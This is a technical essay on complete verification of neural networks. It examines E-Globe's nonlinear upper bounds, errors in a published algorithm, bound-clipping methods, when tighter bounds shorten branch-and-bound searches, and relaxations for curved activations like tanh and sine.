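At radius 0.1, the integer program took an average of 161 seconds. At the same radius, the nonlinear program's average error relative to the size of the true minimum was 3.9 percent, compared with about 500 percent for α-CROWN.

Li and colleagues compared the nonlinear program with a gradient attack, which also gives upper bounds, on colour photographs. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified 57 percent of images correctly. Over the first 100 images at radius 0.03, the attack's bound was on average 0.204 above the true minimum, and the nonlinear program's was 0.003 above. At radius 0.01, the average gap was 0.17 for the attack and 0.0005 for the nonlinear program.

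Li and colleagues also report a bound on all 100 images for the nonlinear program and on only 42 and 21 for the attack. The numbers differ because the paper counts a bound for the attack only when it finds a counterexample. But any allowed input gives an upper bound, including the last one tried by an attack that failed. Where the attack did find a counterexample, a tighter bound could not change the answer. The number of counterexamples that the nonlinear program found and the attack missed would be more useful, but the paper does not give it. The attack took about 0.002 seconds per image, so it could restart from about 500 different inputs in one second, while the nonlinear program took up to 30 seconds.

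Whether the nonlinear program is faster than the integer program depends on the number of unstable neurons. With few, the integer program can be faster. Above about 120, the integer program was typically 100 times slower, and many of its runs reached the 2,500-second limit. The nonlinear program stayed under 30 seconds up to about 180 unstable neurons. But the integer program, if it finishes, gives the exact minimum and a proof, while the nonlinear program gives only an input.

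Li and colleagues report results for the whole search on a single image, number 42, which took the integer program more than 2,000 seconds. E-Globe's upper bound was close to the true minimum from the first rounds, and the gap then closed mainly because β-CROWN's lower bound rose. They conclude that E-Globe is two to three orders of magnitude faster than integer programming, depending on $\epsilon$. A plot in the appendices shows that the lower bound rises faster when a GPU bounds nodes in batches, but the appendices include no results for the whole search on a larger set of problems. Li and colleagues call the loss in coverage minor but do not count how many properties E-Globe proves within a time limit.

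The meaning of the speedup depends on $\epsilon$, which went as high as 1 in the experiments. At the root of property B, CROWN's lower bound is $-0.5$ and the best possible upper bound is 0.5. The gap is therefore 1, so with $\epsilon = 1$ the search stops there without determining whether the property holds. Stopping on the gap guarantees an answer only if $\epsilon$ is smaller than the distance of $f^\star$ from zero, which nobody knows beforehand.

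### Why a tight upper bound proves nothing

The table for the digit images puts upper and lower bounds in one column, although they have different uses. An upper bound 0.43 from $f^\star$ is a better estimate than a lower bound 35.53 from it, but only a lower bound can prove that $f^\star$ is positive. In E-Globe, every verdict that a property holds depends on a lower bound from α-CROWN at the root or β-CROWN in the tree.

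Property B shows that a positive value from the solver doesn't verify the property. If the solver starts at $(-0.5, 0)$, both pre-activations are $-0.5$, so $p_1 = p_2 = 0$ and small changes to the input leave the margin at 2.5. The solver can stop there and report 2.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. If it starts at $(0.5, 0)$, where both neurons are active, it moves right to the edge $x_1 = 1$ and reports the correct minimum, 0.5. Nothing in the solver's output shows which value is the true minimum, so neither rules out a negative margin elsewhere in the square.

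Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to trust the solutions. If every unstable neuron has either $p$ or $q$ strictly positive at the solution, and a standard regularity condition holds, then the solution is the global minimum for its phase pattern. This is because the problem is linear once the phases are fixed, so a local minimum is also global. In their experiments, usually fewer than 5 neurons, and never more than 10, were undecided, meaning that neither $p$ nor $q$ was strictly positive.

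The bad solution for property B satisfies this condition. Both neurons have $q = 0.5$, and 2.5 is the minimum over the triangle where neither is active. The theorem covers only one of the four triangles, and with $n$ unstable neurons it covers only one of up to $2^n$ phase patterns. At the minimum of property A, both pre-activations are 0 and both neurons are undecided, yet the solution is globally optimal. A clear phase pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a tight upper bound. The evidence for tightness comes from experiments on networks with 100 and 512 ReLUs.

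Splitting helps the solver escape flat regions. In the node where neuron 1 is active, the margin is no longer flat anywhere, and descent from any starting point leads to 0.5. So running the solver inside the tree is more reliable than running it once at the root. But when the property is true, even a perfect solver would never close a node, so unless the splits improve, β-CROWN has to visit the same nodes with or without the nonlinear program.

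### An error in the published algorithm

Line 14 of the published algorithm updates the global lower bound incorrectly. After each split, it sets this bound to the maximum of its old value and the children's lower bounds. But a lower bound for the whole problem has to hold in every node, so it can be no higher than the smallest lower bound among the nodes that remain open. The same line correctly sets the global upper bound to the minimum of its old value and the children's upper bounds.

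For example, the algorithm can report that the false property $h_1 \le 1.5$ holds. The property's margin, $1.5 - h_1$, falls to $-0.5$ at the corner $(1, 1)$. CROWN's lower bound at the root is $-0.5$, and a solver started at $(-0.5, 0)$ can stop at a margin of 1.5, which becomes the upper bound. Splitting neuron 1 gives a lower bound of 1.5 in the inactive node and $-0.5$ in the active one. The printed rule takes the maximum, 1.5, so the lower bound now equals the upper bound, and the loop ends with the property reported as true. A nonlinear solve in the active node would have found the counterexample, but the schedule skips most nodes.

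This mistake may be only in the printed algorithm, since the update in the appendix's line-by-line description uses all remaining subdomains, which fits the correct rule. But anyone who implements line 14 as printed will get an unsound verifier. A worked example in the appendix also has a sign error, with $z = h + t$ and $t \ge 0$ where the equation should be $z = h - t$. As printed, the example allows only the input 0.5, with an output of 0.1, but the network's true minimum is $-2.9$.

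### What a lower bound would take

To turn a nonlinear solve into a proof, the verifier must show that no other input has a lower margin. It can examine every phase pattern, directly or through branch and bound, but that means solving the original problem. Alternatively, it can use the solver's multipliers to build a dual certificate, which bounds the margin at all inputs at once.

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, show how this works when the product conditions are quadratic. Let $v$ list the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs. Adding each constraint to the margin with a multiplier of the right sign gives a lower bound of the form $c + v^\top S v$, where the multipliers determine the constant $c$ and the matrix $S$. If $S$ is positive semidefinite, the second term is never negative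 and $f^\star \ge c$. Otherwise, the term can be no lower than the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ times the squared length of $v$. If that squared length is at most $R^2$, then

$$f^\star \;\ge\; c + R^2 \min\{0,\ \lambda_{\min}(S)\}.$$

This holds for any multipliers, including those from a solver that stopped at a poor local minimum. Suppose the multipliers give $c = 0.3$ and a smallest eigenvalue of $-0.001$. The bound is 0.2 when $R^2 = 100$, which proves the property, but it falls to $-0.7$ when $R^2 = 1{,}000$, which is too low to prove it. The multipliers therefore have to be nearly perfect in a large network.

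Such a certificate also cannot prove a bound above the minimum of the semidefinite relaxation, because the exact problem and the relaxation have the same dual. For property B that limit is 0.086, even if the solver has found an input that attains the true minimum of 0.5. A bound of 0.086 is still enough to prove the property, but where the semidefinite bound is negative, an exact local solution cannot improve it.

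Chiu and Zhang solve a version between the exact problem and the full relaxation, in which the matrix may have a rank of up to 10. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, with changes limited to a Euclidean ball, they certified 76.2 percent of images. Linear relaxations certified 20.9 percent and α,β-CROWN 67.2 percent, and the attack showed that at most 77.4 percent were robust. The running time was comparable to that of LP-ALL, the optimal linear relaxation, which is much too slow for most nodes of a tree. *(DNN)^2* adds constraints to improve the best attainable bound, but they make the multipliers harder to find. E-Globe does not compute this kind of certificate.

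### What the upper bound is good for

An exact nonlinear program is most clearly useful when a property is false, since one counterexample disproves it. Gradient attacks find most counterexamples almost instantly, but they can miss some. Tjeng and colleagues used exact solutions to check which ones an attack missed on networks trained to resist changes up to a given radius. The attack's success rate fell sharply when the nearest counterexample was almost at that radius. A network could therefore withstand the attack without being robust, and an exact nonlinear program might find the counterexamples the attack misses. Li and colleagues tested only networks with ordinary training, so their results don't show whether it would.

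Oliva also looks for counterexamples, but it changes the order in which the verifier visits nodes instead of using a nonlinear solver. Over 690 problems, Zhang and colleagues measured a median speedup of about 2.2 over the same verifier visiting nodes in the order they arose. The median was about 7 on the Base network and close to 1 on a small digit classifier. E-Globe would have to find counterexamples sooner than Oliva does to justify its extra time, and nobody has published that comparison.

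E-Globe's other advantage is that it measures how safe a network is. A yes-or-no verifier stops when the lower bound reaches zero. If the constant in property B were 3, CROWN would prove the property at the root with a bound of 0, and the user would not learn that the true margin is 1. A good upper bound shows how much of the remaining gap is relaxation error, and it lets the search discard any node whose lower bound is within $\epsilon$ of it. An engineer comparing two controllers may well want to know the margin, but finding it requires a longer search, because nodes with positive lower bounds have to stay open until the gap closes.

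The evidence for better branching is thin. On image 42, the lower bound rose faster with the pattern bonus than with filtered smart branching alone. The difference became clear after about 200 rounds, and $\lambda = 0.1$ worked best. With 200 unstable neurons, one more match adds only $0.1/200 = 0.0005$ to the score, so the bonus mostly matters when splits are nearly tied. Tests on more than one problem are needed to distinguish such a small effect from luck.

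Li, Song and Li get their guiding input, the corner where CROWN's bound is lowest, without extra computation. They decided against solving a linear program at each node to find a better point, because such solvers run on the CPU and would delay a GPU that bounds thousands of nodes at once. The same objection applies to Ipopt, though E-Globe reduces the delay by calling it rarely. CROWN's corner also shows where the relaxation is worst, which is the error a split has to remove, while the nonlinear program's solution shows where the network itself comes closest to failing.

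## When a smaller search tree saves time

Joint constraints, semidefinite bounds and nonlinear solves all take longer than a CROWN pass, and their proponents expect a smaller tree to make up for it. Suppose a search with loose bounds visits $N_0$ nodes and spends $t_0$ seconds on each, on average, while a search with tighter bounds visits $N_1$ nodes and spends $t_1$ seconds on each. The tighter search is faster when $N_1 t_1 < N_0 t_0$, or equivalently when

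$$\frac{N_0}{N_1} \;>\; \frac{t_1}{t_0}.$$

Tighter bounds save time only if they reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than they increase the time spent on each. A method that halves the number of subproblems but triples the time for each makes the search take 1.5 times as long. MN-BaB's joint constraints cut the number of subproblems on one residual network at least a hundredfold, but the average time fell by only 14 percent.

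### Overheads, batches and unfinished searches

The times in this rule cover everything a verifier does at a node, including choosing the split and moving data. If everything except computing the bound takes 10 milliseconds, replacing a 0.1-millisecond bound with a 10-millisecond one only roughly doubles the time per node. A slow bound is therefore easier to justify in a verifier that already spends a lot of time on other work at each node.

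Some methods do their extra work once, at the root. If this takes $S$ seconds, the condition becomes $S + N_1 t_1 < N_0 t_0$. β-CROWN averaged 0.44 milliseconds per branch on the Base network. At that rate, a 5-second setup has to eliminate more than 11,000 branches to save time, and most properties never need that many.

Batching weakens the link between the number of nodes and the running time. A GPU with room for 1,024 nodes takes about as long to bound 10 nodes as 1,024. A full tree with ten levels of splits has 2,047 nodes, but the GPU can process it in 11 rounds, one for each level including the root. Removing the last level halves the number of nodes but saves only one round. A smaller tree saves time in proportion to the nodes removed only when there are enough open nodes to keep the GPU full.

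Searches that time out need to be analyzed separately. If the search with looser bounds would never finish, any tighter search that does finish is worth the extra time per node, however long that is. Averages that count a timeout as the full time limit hide this advantage. Timeouts also distort node counts, because the number of nodes visited before a timeout measures the verifier's speed and does not show how many nodes a proof would need.

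### How much a level is worth

A full binary tree with $d$ levels of splits has $2^{d+1} - 1$ nodes. If a tighter bound closes every branch $k$ levels earlier, the tree has $2^{d-k+1} - 1$ nodes, which is smaller by a factor of about $2^k$. With $d = 10$ and $k = 3$, the count falls from 2,047 to 255. $k$ depends on how much each split raises the bound. If the root's bound is $-1$ and every split raises it by 0.1, the search needs ten levels, while a method that starts at $-0.7$ and gains as much from each split needs seven.

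Real trees are seldom full. In the extreme case, one child closes at every split and the tree is a single chain with $2d + 1$ nodes. A chain with ten levels has 21 nodes, and removing three levels saves only six. Most trees lie somewhere between a chain and a full tree. If an average of $r$ of the two children stay open after a split, with $r$ above 1, removing $k$ levels from a deep tree divides its size by roughly $r^k$. For $r = 1.2$, removing ten levels makes the tree about 6 times smaller, compared with 1,024 times for a full tree. At $r = 1.2$, a bound that takes a thousand times as long to compute would have to remove about 38 levels to break even.

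So it's safer to measure both factors than to argue from the exponential worst case. De Palma and colleagues measured both for three ways of bounding the margin, keeping the rest of the verifier unchanged. The first was a single backward pass, taking the better of CROWN's bound and one with Fast-Lin's slopes. The second ran an iterative solver on the dual of the triangle linear program for 100 steps. The third solved the linear program exactly. These are the averages on the Deep network, with a time limit of one hour.

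| Bound on the margin | Nodes | Seconds | Milliseconds per node | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 382,353 | 2,055 | 5.4 | 53% |
| Iterative solver | 18,140 | 207 | 11.4 | 3% |
| Exact linear program | 848 | 783 | 923 | 7% |

Replacing the single pass with the iterative solver cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 21 and doubles the time per node, so the search is much faster overall. Moving from the iterative solver to the exact program cuts the nodes by another factor of 21 but raises the time per node 81-fold, so the search slows down. Part of that 81-fold increase comes from hardware, because the exact solver ran on six processor cores and the others ran on a GPU. Tested by themselves, iterative solvers of this kind took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. Inside the tree they took only twice as long, presumably because every node also had to recompute its intermediate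 bounds.

The result is not evidence against β-CROWN, which also starts from a backward pass but adds multipliers for the split constraints. The single pass used here had no such multipliers, so it could not carry anything from a parent subproblem to its children.

### Intermediate bounds at the root or at every node

Splitting a neuron can narrow the interval of every neuron in later layers, so a verifier can update those intervals after each split. But each later neuron needs a lower and an upper bound, so a medium-sized convolutional network requires thousands of bound computations at each node of the search tree. De Palma and colleagues therefore tried computing these intermediate bounds once, at the root, and reusing them throughout the tree. Both versions in this table use the better of the bounds from CROWN and from Fast-Lin's slopes for the intermediate bounds, and the iterative solver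 for the margin.

| Network | Intermediate bounds | Nodes | Seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | after every split | 56,824 | 385 | 7% |
| Base | root only | 97,219 | 329 | 7% |
| Wide | after every split | 15,750 | 248 | 6% |
| Wide | root only | 43,953 | 230 | 6% |
| Deep | after every split | 490 | 18.0 | 0% |
| Deep | root only | 534 | 11.4 | 0% |

Computing the bounds only at the root was faster than updating them after each split on all three networks. The Deep network gives the cleanest comparison because every search on it finished. There, updating the bounds shrank the tree by a factor of 1.09, but each node took 1.7 times as long.

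On Wide, the two factors are close, at 2.8 and 3.0, but timeouts dominate both. Six percent of properties used the full hour under both methods, which adds 216 seconds to each average. Without them, the root-only search took about 15 seconds per property and the other about 34. Timeouts also distort the node counts. If the unfinished searches ran at average speed, they account for about 41,000 of the 43,953 nodes, so the root-only tree looks large mainly because that search processed more nodes in an hour.

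The same experiment includes a case where tighter bounds saved time. Before trying root-only bounds, De Palma and colleagues replaced interval arithmetic with CROWN in the updates after each split. On Deep, this cut the tree from 1,704 nodes to 490 and doubled the time per node, so the average time fell from 31 seconds to 18. The ablation therefore favours root-only bounds over one way of updating them, a full set of backward passes at every node. An update that required sufficiently little computation could still be faster than using root-only bounds.

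### Clipping

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents such an update, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. It uses linear constraints that the search has already computed and would otherwise discard.

One source is the final bound. At the root of property B, CROWN's linear function is $0.5 - x_1$. Its minimum is negative, so the node stays open, but the function is non-negative wherever $x_1 \le 0.5$, which proves the property for all those inputs. Only the strip with $x_1 \ge 0.5$ is left. On that strip, the intervals of $z_1$ and $z_2$ shrink from $[-2, 2]$ to $[-0.5, 2]$, and the upper line of each neuron becomes $0.8z + 0.4$. A second CROWN pass gives

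$$f_B \;\ge\; 2.5 - 0.8\,(z_1 + z_2) - 0.8 = 1.7 - 1.6\,x_1 \;\ge\; 0.1.$$

Two passes proved the property without a split, whereas branch and bound needed five nodes. The splits are the other source of constraints. If a node fixes a deep neuron as active, the linear upper bound on the neuron's pre-activation must be nonnegative at every input the node allows, which is another linear constraint on the input.

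Most constraints don't line up with a coordinate as neatly as $x_1 \ge 0.5$. For a general constraint $g \cdot x + h \le 0$ on a box with centre $\hat x$ and half-widths $\varepsilon$, relaxed clipping looks for the smallest box that holds all the remaining inputs:

1. Choose a coordinate $i$ and set every other coordinate to the value that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy.
2. Solve for $x_i$. If $g_i$ is positive, this gives an upper limit,
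$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{-h - \sum_{j \ne i} \bigl(g_j \hat x_j - |g_j|\,\varepsilon_j\bigr)}{g_i},$$
and if $g_i$ is negative, the same expression is a lower limit.
3. Repeat for the other coordinates, and keep each new limit that is tighter than the old one.
4. Minimise and maximise the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons over the smaller box.

None of these steps needs a new backward pass. In an example with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues report a time of 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

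A box may still contain many inputs that violate the constraint. Complete clipping avoids this by applying the constraint directly to each neuron's bound. It minimises the neuron's linear lower bound $a \cdot x + c$ over the part of the box where $g \cdot x + h \le 0$. With one multiplier $\beta$ for the constraint, the dual problem is

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \; D(\beta), \qquad D(\beta) = (a + \beta g) \cdot \hat x - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j|\,\varepsilon_j + c + \beta h.$$

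β-CROWN uses the same method for split constraints, but here there is only one unknown, so gradient ascent is unnecessary. $D$ is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints where some $a_j + \beta g_j$ is zero. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and stops where the slope changes from positive to negative, which gives an exact answer for one constraint.

For example, suppose the inputs still undecided in the square are those with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and some neuron has the linear lower bound $2x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. Then

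$$D(\beta) = \beta - |2 - \beta| - |1 - \beta| - 0.5.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is $-3.5$, the bound without clipping. It rises to $-0.5$ at the breakpoint $\beta = 1$ and to 0.5 at the breakpoint $\beta = 2$, then falls. The neuron's lower bound is therefore 0.5, so it is always active and its ReLU needs no relaxation. Relaxed clipping would shrink the box to $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$, where the minimum is $-0.5$ and the neuron may still look unstable. Each ReLU that clipping stabilises halves the worst-case number of phase patterns.

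With several constraints, complete clipping goes through them once, adjusting one multiplier at a time. The resulting bound is always valid but may not be the tightest possible. On one aircraft problem, a round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the linear programming solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had a similar average error. Running Gurobi to completion took 2.50 seconds, so nearly all its time went into starting up.

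### Two benchmarks that disagree

Zhou and colleagues report node counts and total times for three competition benchmarks that call for input splitting. The table includes two of them, lsnc (the stability of neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems), and a single hard problem from the third, on aircraft networks. The last two columns compare each method with α,β-CROWN without clipping. Relaxed clipping here includes a refinement that clips after each split, so that both halves can use their parent's constraint.

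| Benchmark | Clipping | Nodes | Seconds | Nodes fall by | Time per node rises by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142,293,985 | 115 | | |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| lsnc | complete | 5,334,421 | 84 | 26.7 | 19.5 |
| nn4sys | none | 4,440,252 | 1,581 | | |
| nn4sys | relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| nn4sys | complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Aircraft problem 73 | none | 5,474,527 | 19.2 | | |
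| Aircraft problem 73 | relaxed | 229,755 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 3.3 |
| Aircraft problem 73 | complete | 112,431 | 3.6 | 48.7 | 9.1 |

On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96 percent of the nodes but cut the time by only 27 percent. Without clipping, each node took 0.8 microseconds, so almost any extra work multiplies that time. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the tree, but the search took 1.8 times as long.

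Comparing complete clipping with no clipping overstates its benefit, because relaxed clipping is also available. On nn4sys, switching from relaxed to complete clipping removed only 7 percent of the remaining nodes and made each node take 2.6 times as long. On aircraft problem 73, the switch halved the size of the tree but nearly tripled the time per node. It saved time only on lsnc, and only slightly, because it reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 12.4 but each node took 10.7 times as long.

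Most of the apparent speedup on the aircraft networks comes from one timeout. The benchmark total falls from 281 seconds without clipping to 150 with relaxed clipping. Clipping halved the search trees for the easy problems, but they averaged about 1.03 seconds with or without it. Without clipping, these problems and problem 73 take only about 160 seconds in total. The other 120 seconds match the time limit for problem 65, which α,β-CROWN could not solve without clipping. This harder problem took 7.7 seconds with relaxed clipping and 6.9 with complete clipping, the tighter method.

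The strongest evidence for complete clipping comes from searches that otherwise don't finish. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues' slides for *Clip-and-Verify* list times for three stability problems, with a limit of three days each. Verifying a cart that balances a pole took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping. For a simulated quadrotor, the search timed out without clipping, took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and took about 22 with complete clipping. Over a larger region for the same quadrotor, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours. On the smaller quadrotor problem, complete clipping visited 1.1 billion nodes, compared with 2.6 billion for relaxed clipping, and took slightly less time per node. It is unclear why the time per node was lower, but the smaller tree did not require the usual extra time per node.

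Clipping also helped prove more properties of image classifiers, where the search splits neurons. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it raised the number of properties β-CROWN proved from 119 to 126, and the number BICCOS proved from 121 to 131. For the properties β-CROWN solved, the average search tree shrank from 1,536 nodes to 153, but the average time fell only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, clipping raised the number β-CROWN proved from 135 to 140, but the average time rose slightly, perhaps because the additional properties were hard to prove.

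### Exact programs for the final bound

Complete clipping is approximate when there are many constraints, and this matters when the region to verify isn't a box. In control problems, the region often has slanted sides or a hole around the target state. If a verifier encloses such a region in a box, the worst value it finds may be at a corner outside the region.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Fit-LRP*, leave the hidden layers alone and tighten only the last step. They divide the region into convex pieces with flat sides, minimise CROWN's final linear function over each piece with an exact linear program, and take the lowest result. The programs have as many variables as the network has inputs, four or eight in these experiments, so each solves quickly. In a spacecraft docking problem, the enclosing box gave a bound of $-23.1$ on the margin in four of the eight cases. The exact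 programs gave 0.82 and proved those cases without a split. (Yarbrough and colleagues bound a function from above to show that it is negative, so the signs here are reversed.)

They also verified the stability of a robot arm and of a controlled epidemic model, after dividing each state space into about 3,000 regions. All the runs in the table used a CPU core and no GPU.

| System | Search | Nodes | Most in one region | Seconds |
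|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Clip-and-Verify | 303,942 | 36,372 | 9,701 |
| Robot arm | Clip-and-Verify with exact final bound | 167,795 | 2,198 | 8,806 |
| Robot arm | Simple search with exact final bound | 135,290 | 1,853 | 8,253 |
| Epidemic | Clip-and-Verify | 474,538 | 42,543 | 6,078 |
| Epidemic | Clip-and-Verify with exact final bound | 366,869 | 38,125 | 5,791 |
| Epidemic | Simple search with exact final bound | 38,356 | 909 | 4,178 |

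Adding the exact programs to Clip-and-Verify cut the nodes for the robot arm by a factor of 1.8 and the total time by 9 percent. For the hardest region, though, the tree fell from 36,372 nodes to 1,890 and the time from 103 seconds to 10.4. This region had 11 slanted sides and the smallest margin of any region, about 0.00005, so even slightly loose bounds forced many splits.

On the hardest region of the epidemic model, Yarbrough and colleagues report a 47-fold reduction in branching, from 42,543 to 909. Adding exact linear programs to Clip-and-Verify only lowered the count to 38,125, so most of the reduction must come from some other difference between the two searches. Likewise, their method on one core ran 6.1 times faster than α,β-CROWN on a GPU, but α,β-CROWN searched the whole state space as a single problem. Clip-and-Verify, working region by region on one core, was already 4.2 times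 faster than the GPU run. The linear programs still run only on CPUs.

### Tightening selectively

A verifier can tighten bounds for only some of the neurons. For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues rank the unstable neurons in each layer with a score taken from BaBSR and apply complete clipping only to the highest-scoring ones. On Tiny ImageNet, clipping the top 20 in each layer needed 15.1 seconds and 342 nodes on average. Clipping all of them reduced the tree to 278 nodes but took 22.7 seconds. Clipping 20 chosen at random took 18.1 seconds, so the ranking saved time. On lsnc, however, the time fell steadily as the share of clipped neurons rose, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 with all.

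On CNN-A-Mix, clipping 20 neurons per layer raised the number of properties proved from 84 to 86, and the average time barely changed, from 4.20 to 4.24 seconds. Clipping all the neurons cut the average search tree size by more than two thirds, but it doubled the time, and one of those 86 properties timed out.

The right amount of tightening can also change during a search. De Palma and colleagues observed that splits tend to raise the bound less as the tree gets deeper, so at some depth the time is better spent on tighter bounds. Their verifier tracks $i$, a running average of how much the bound rises from parent to child. It has several settings for its iterative solver, and moves from one to the next when

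$$i \;<\; (L_{\text{next}} - L_{\text{now}})\,\frac{t_{\text{now}}}{t_{\text{next}}},$$

where $L$ is the bound that a setting gives on a test node and $t$ the time it takes. If the next setting raises the test bound by 0.3 and takes three times as long, the verifier switches once splits gain less than 0.1. On Wide, this made the tree 3.9 times smaller and each node 2.8 times slower. The average time fell from 230 to 166 seconds, and the timeouts fell from 6 to 4 percent, which accounts for essentially all the time saved. On Base and Deep the gain was under 10 percent.

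Selective tightening is most likely to save time on a property with a small margin, where the tree would otherwise be too large to search within the time limit or would at least keep the GPU full for many rounds. It also needs a quick way to compute better bounds, such as reusing constraints the search already has or solving small optimization problems, and a score to identify the neurons with the largest relaxation error. Because the size of a tree is unknown before the search, a reasonable default is to start with loose bounds and tighten only the nodes that stay open, so that easy properties finish before the extra work begins.

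## Activations that curve

Much of the argument so far depends on ReLU being straight on either side of zero. Because of this, a split makes the neuron exactly linear, a finite number of splits are enough to decide any property, and an integer program can describe the network without error. Other common activations have no straight pieces. Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and tanh are S-shaped, GeLU is a smoothed ReLU used in many language models, and some networks that represent images use sine. Transformers and controllers also multiply neuron values. CROWN's backward pass still works because it only needs a straight line above each function and another below. In the original CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues put the extra computing time for sigmoid, tanh and arctan at about 20 percent.

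### Tangents and chords

Tanh bends upward for negative $z$ and downward for positive $z$, with its inflection point at 0. Where a function bends downward, the chord between an interval's endpoints lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. Where it bends upward, the positions are reversed. One chord and one tangent therefore bound the function on any interval that lies on one side of the inflection point.

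An interval that contains the inflection point usually needs two tangents. Suppose the small network uses tanh instead of ReLU, so that neuron 1 has the interval $[-2, 2]$. Its upper line starts at the left end of the curve, $(-2, -0.964)$, and touches the curve again at a point $d > 0$, where

$$\tanh'(d) = \frac{\tanh(d) + 0.964}{d + 2}.$$

A binary search gives $d \approx 0.77$ and a slope of 0.582. By symmetry, the two lines are

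$$0.582\,z - 0.199 \;\le\; \tanh(z) \;\le\; 0.582\,z + 0.199,$$

which are 0.398 apart everywhere. The search has to round $d$ upwards, because a tangent at a smaller $d$ passes below the left end of the curve and is not a valid upper line. On $[-2, 0.5]$, the point 0.77 lies outside the interval, and the chord serves as the upper line.

Neuron 3 has the interval $[0, 2]$, so as a ReLU it was stable and added no error. With tanh, its lower line is the chord, $0.482z$, and its upper line can be the tangent at $z = 1$, which is $0.420z + 0.342$. Every neuron whose pre-activation can vary now adds some error.

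The tangent at any other point of $[0, 2]$ would also have been valid. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) calls a line tightest if no other valid line is closer to the function throughout the interval, and notes that there can be many such lines. For a ReLU, every lower line with a slope from 0 to 1 is one of them. A verifier can tune the tangent point by gradient ascent, just as α-CROWN tunes the slope. With a curved activation, it can tune the upper line too. For neuron 1, that line can touch the curve anywhere from 0.77 to 2. The upper line of a ReLU is fixed, which kept the bound for property B at $-0.5$.

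Sine alternates between concave and convex. On $[0, \pi]$, the chord gives $h \ge 0$ and the tangent at the peak gives $h \le 1$. For longer intervals, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) first test whether the chord is a valid bound in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. If it isn't, they use a tangent with an adjustable touching point. For the lower line, this point can lie near the first trough or near the last, and the flat line $h \ge -1$ lies between those two options.

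A product of two variables needs planes instead of lines. Since $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are both non-negative, so is their product, and the same holds for $u_x - x$ and $u_y - y$. Multiplying out gives

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y.$$

Two upper planes follow in the same way, and the four are called the McCormick envelopes. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, so the weight can also be tuned. If both variables lie in $[-1, 1]$, the lower planes are $-x - y - 1$ and $x + y - 1$. At the centre both equal $-1$, although the product is 0. In general the error at the centre is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so halving one interval only halves the error.

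### What a split leaves behind

Splitting the tanh of neuron 1 at zero reduces the total area between its lines only from 1.59 to 1.12. Splitting the halves at $-1$ and $1$ reduces it to 0.25. On narrow intervals, the gap between the lines shrinks roughly with the square of the width, so halving the width reduces the gap to about a quarter, but the gap never reaches zero.

For example, suppose two neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ both compute $\tanh(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, and the margin is $f = h_1 - h_2 + m$, where $m$ is a constant. The neurons cancel, so the true minimum is $m$. A verifier that relaxes them separately bounds $h_1$ from below by its chord and $h_2$ from above by a tangent. With the best tangent, its lower bound on $f$ is $m - 0.28$ over the whole interval, $m - 0.08$ when the interval is split into two equal pieces, and $m - 0.02$ with four. Four pieces are therefore enough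 to prove the property if $m = 0.05$, but no finite number is enough if $m = 0$.

Curved activations weaken the guarantee of completeness because they have no finite set of linear phases, so the verifier can always split them again. If the true minimum margin is positive, splitting the inputs finely enough still gives a proof, since every interval in the network shrinks with the input box. If it is negative, the search eventually evaluates a counterexample, because inputs near the worst one also have negative margins. Only a minimum of exactly zero can keep the search running forever, but a small positive minimum can still take too long to prove. If the minimum is a hundred times smaller, the pieces near it have to be about ten times narrower in every direction.

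Some solvers make this limit explicit. dReal, which decides logical formulas over nonlinear functions, takes a numerical tolerance as part of the query.

### Choosing the neuron and the point

Shi and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN's neuron splitting to general nonlinear operations. Their method, GenBaB, must choose both which neuron to split and where to split it. The midpoint can be a poor choice. On $[0, 5]$, the area between tanh's upper and lower linear bounds is 2.43. Splitting at 2.5 reduces the total area to 0.90, but splitting at 1.4 reduces it to 0.42, because tanh is nearly flat beyond 2.

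GenBaB computes this area for many possible points and stores the best one for each interval between $-5$ and 5 in a table. During the search, it looks up the closest interval. If a neuron feeds several nonlinear operations, as in LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), it adds up their areas. GenBaB builds the table once per network, which takes less than two minutes for a single activation and about 12 minutes for a network with products. Choosing by area ignores the property being verified, a weakness it shares with CROWN's static slope rule.

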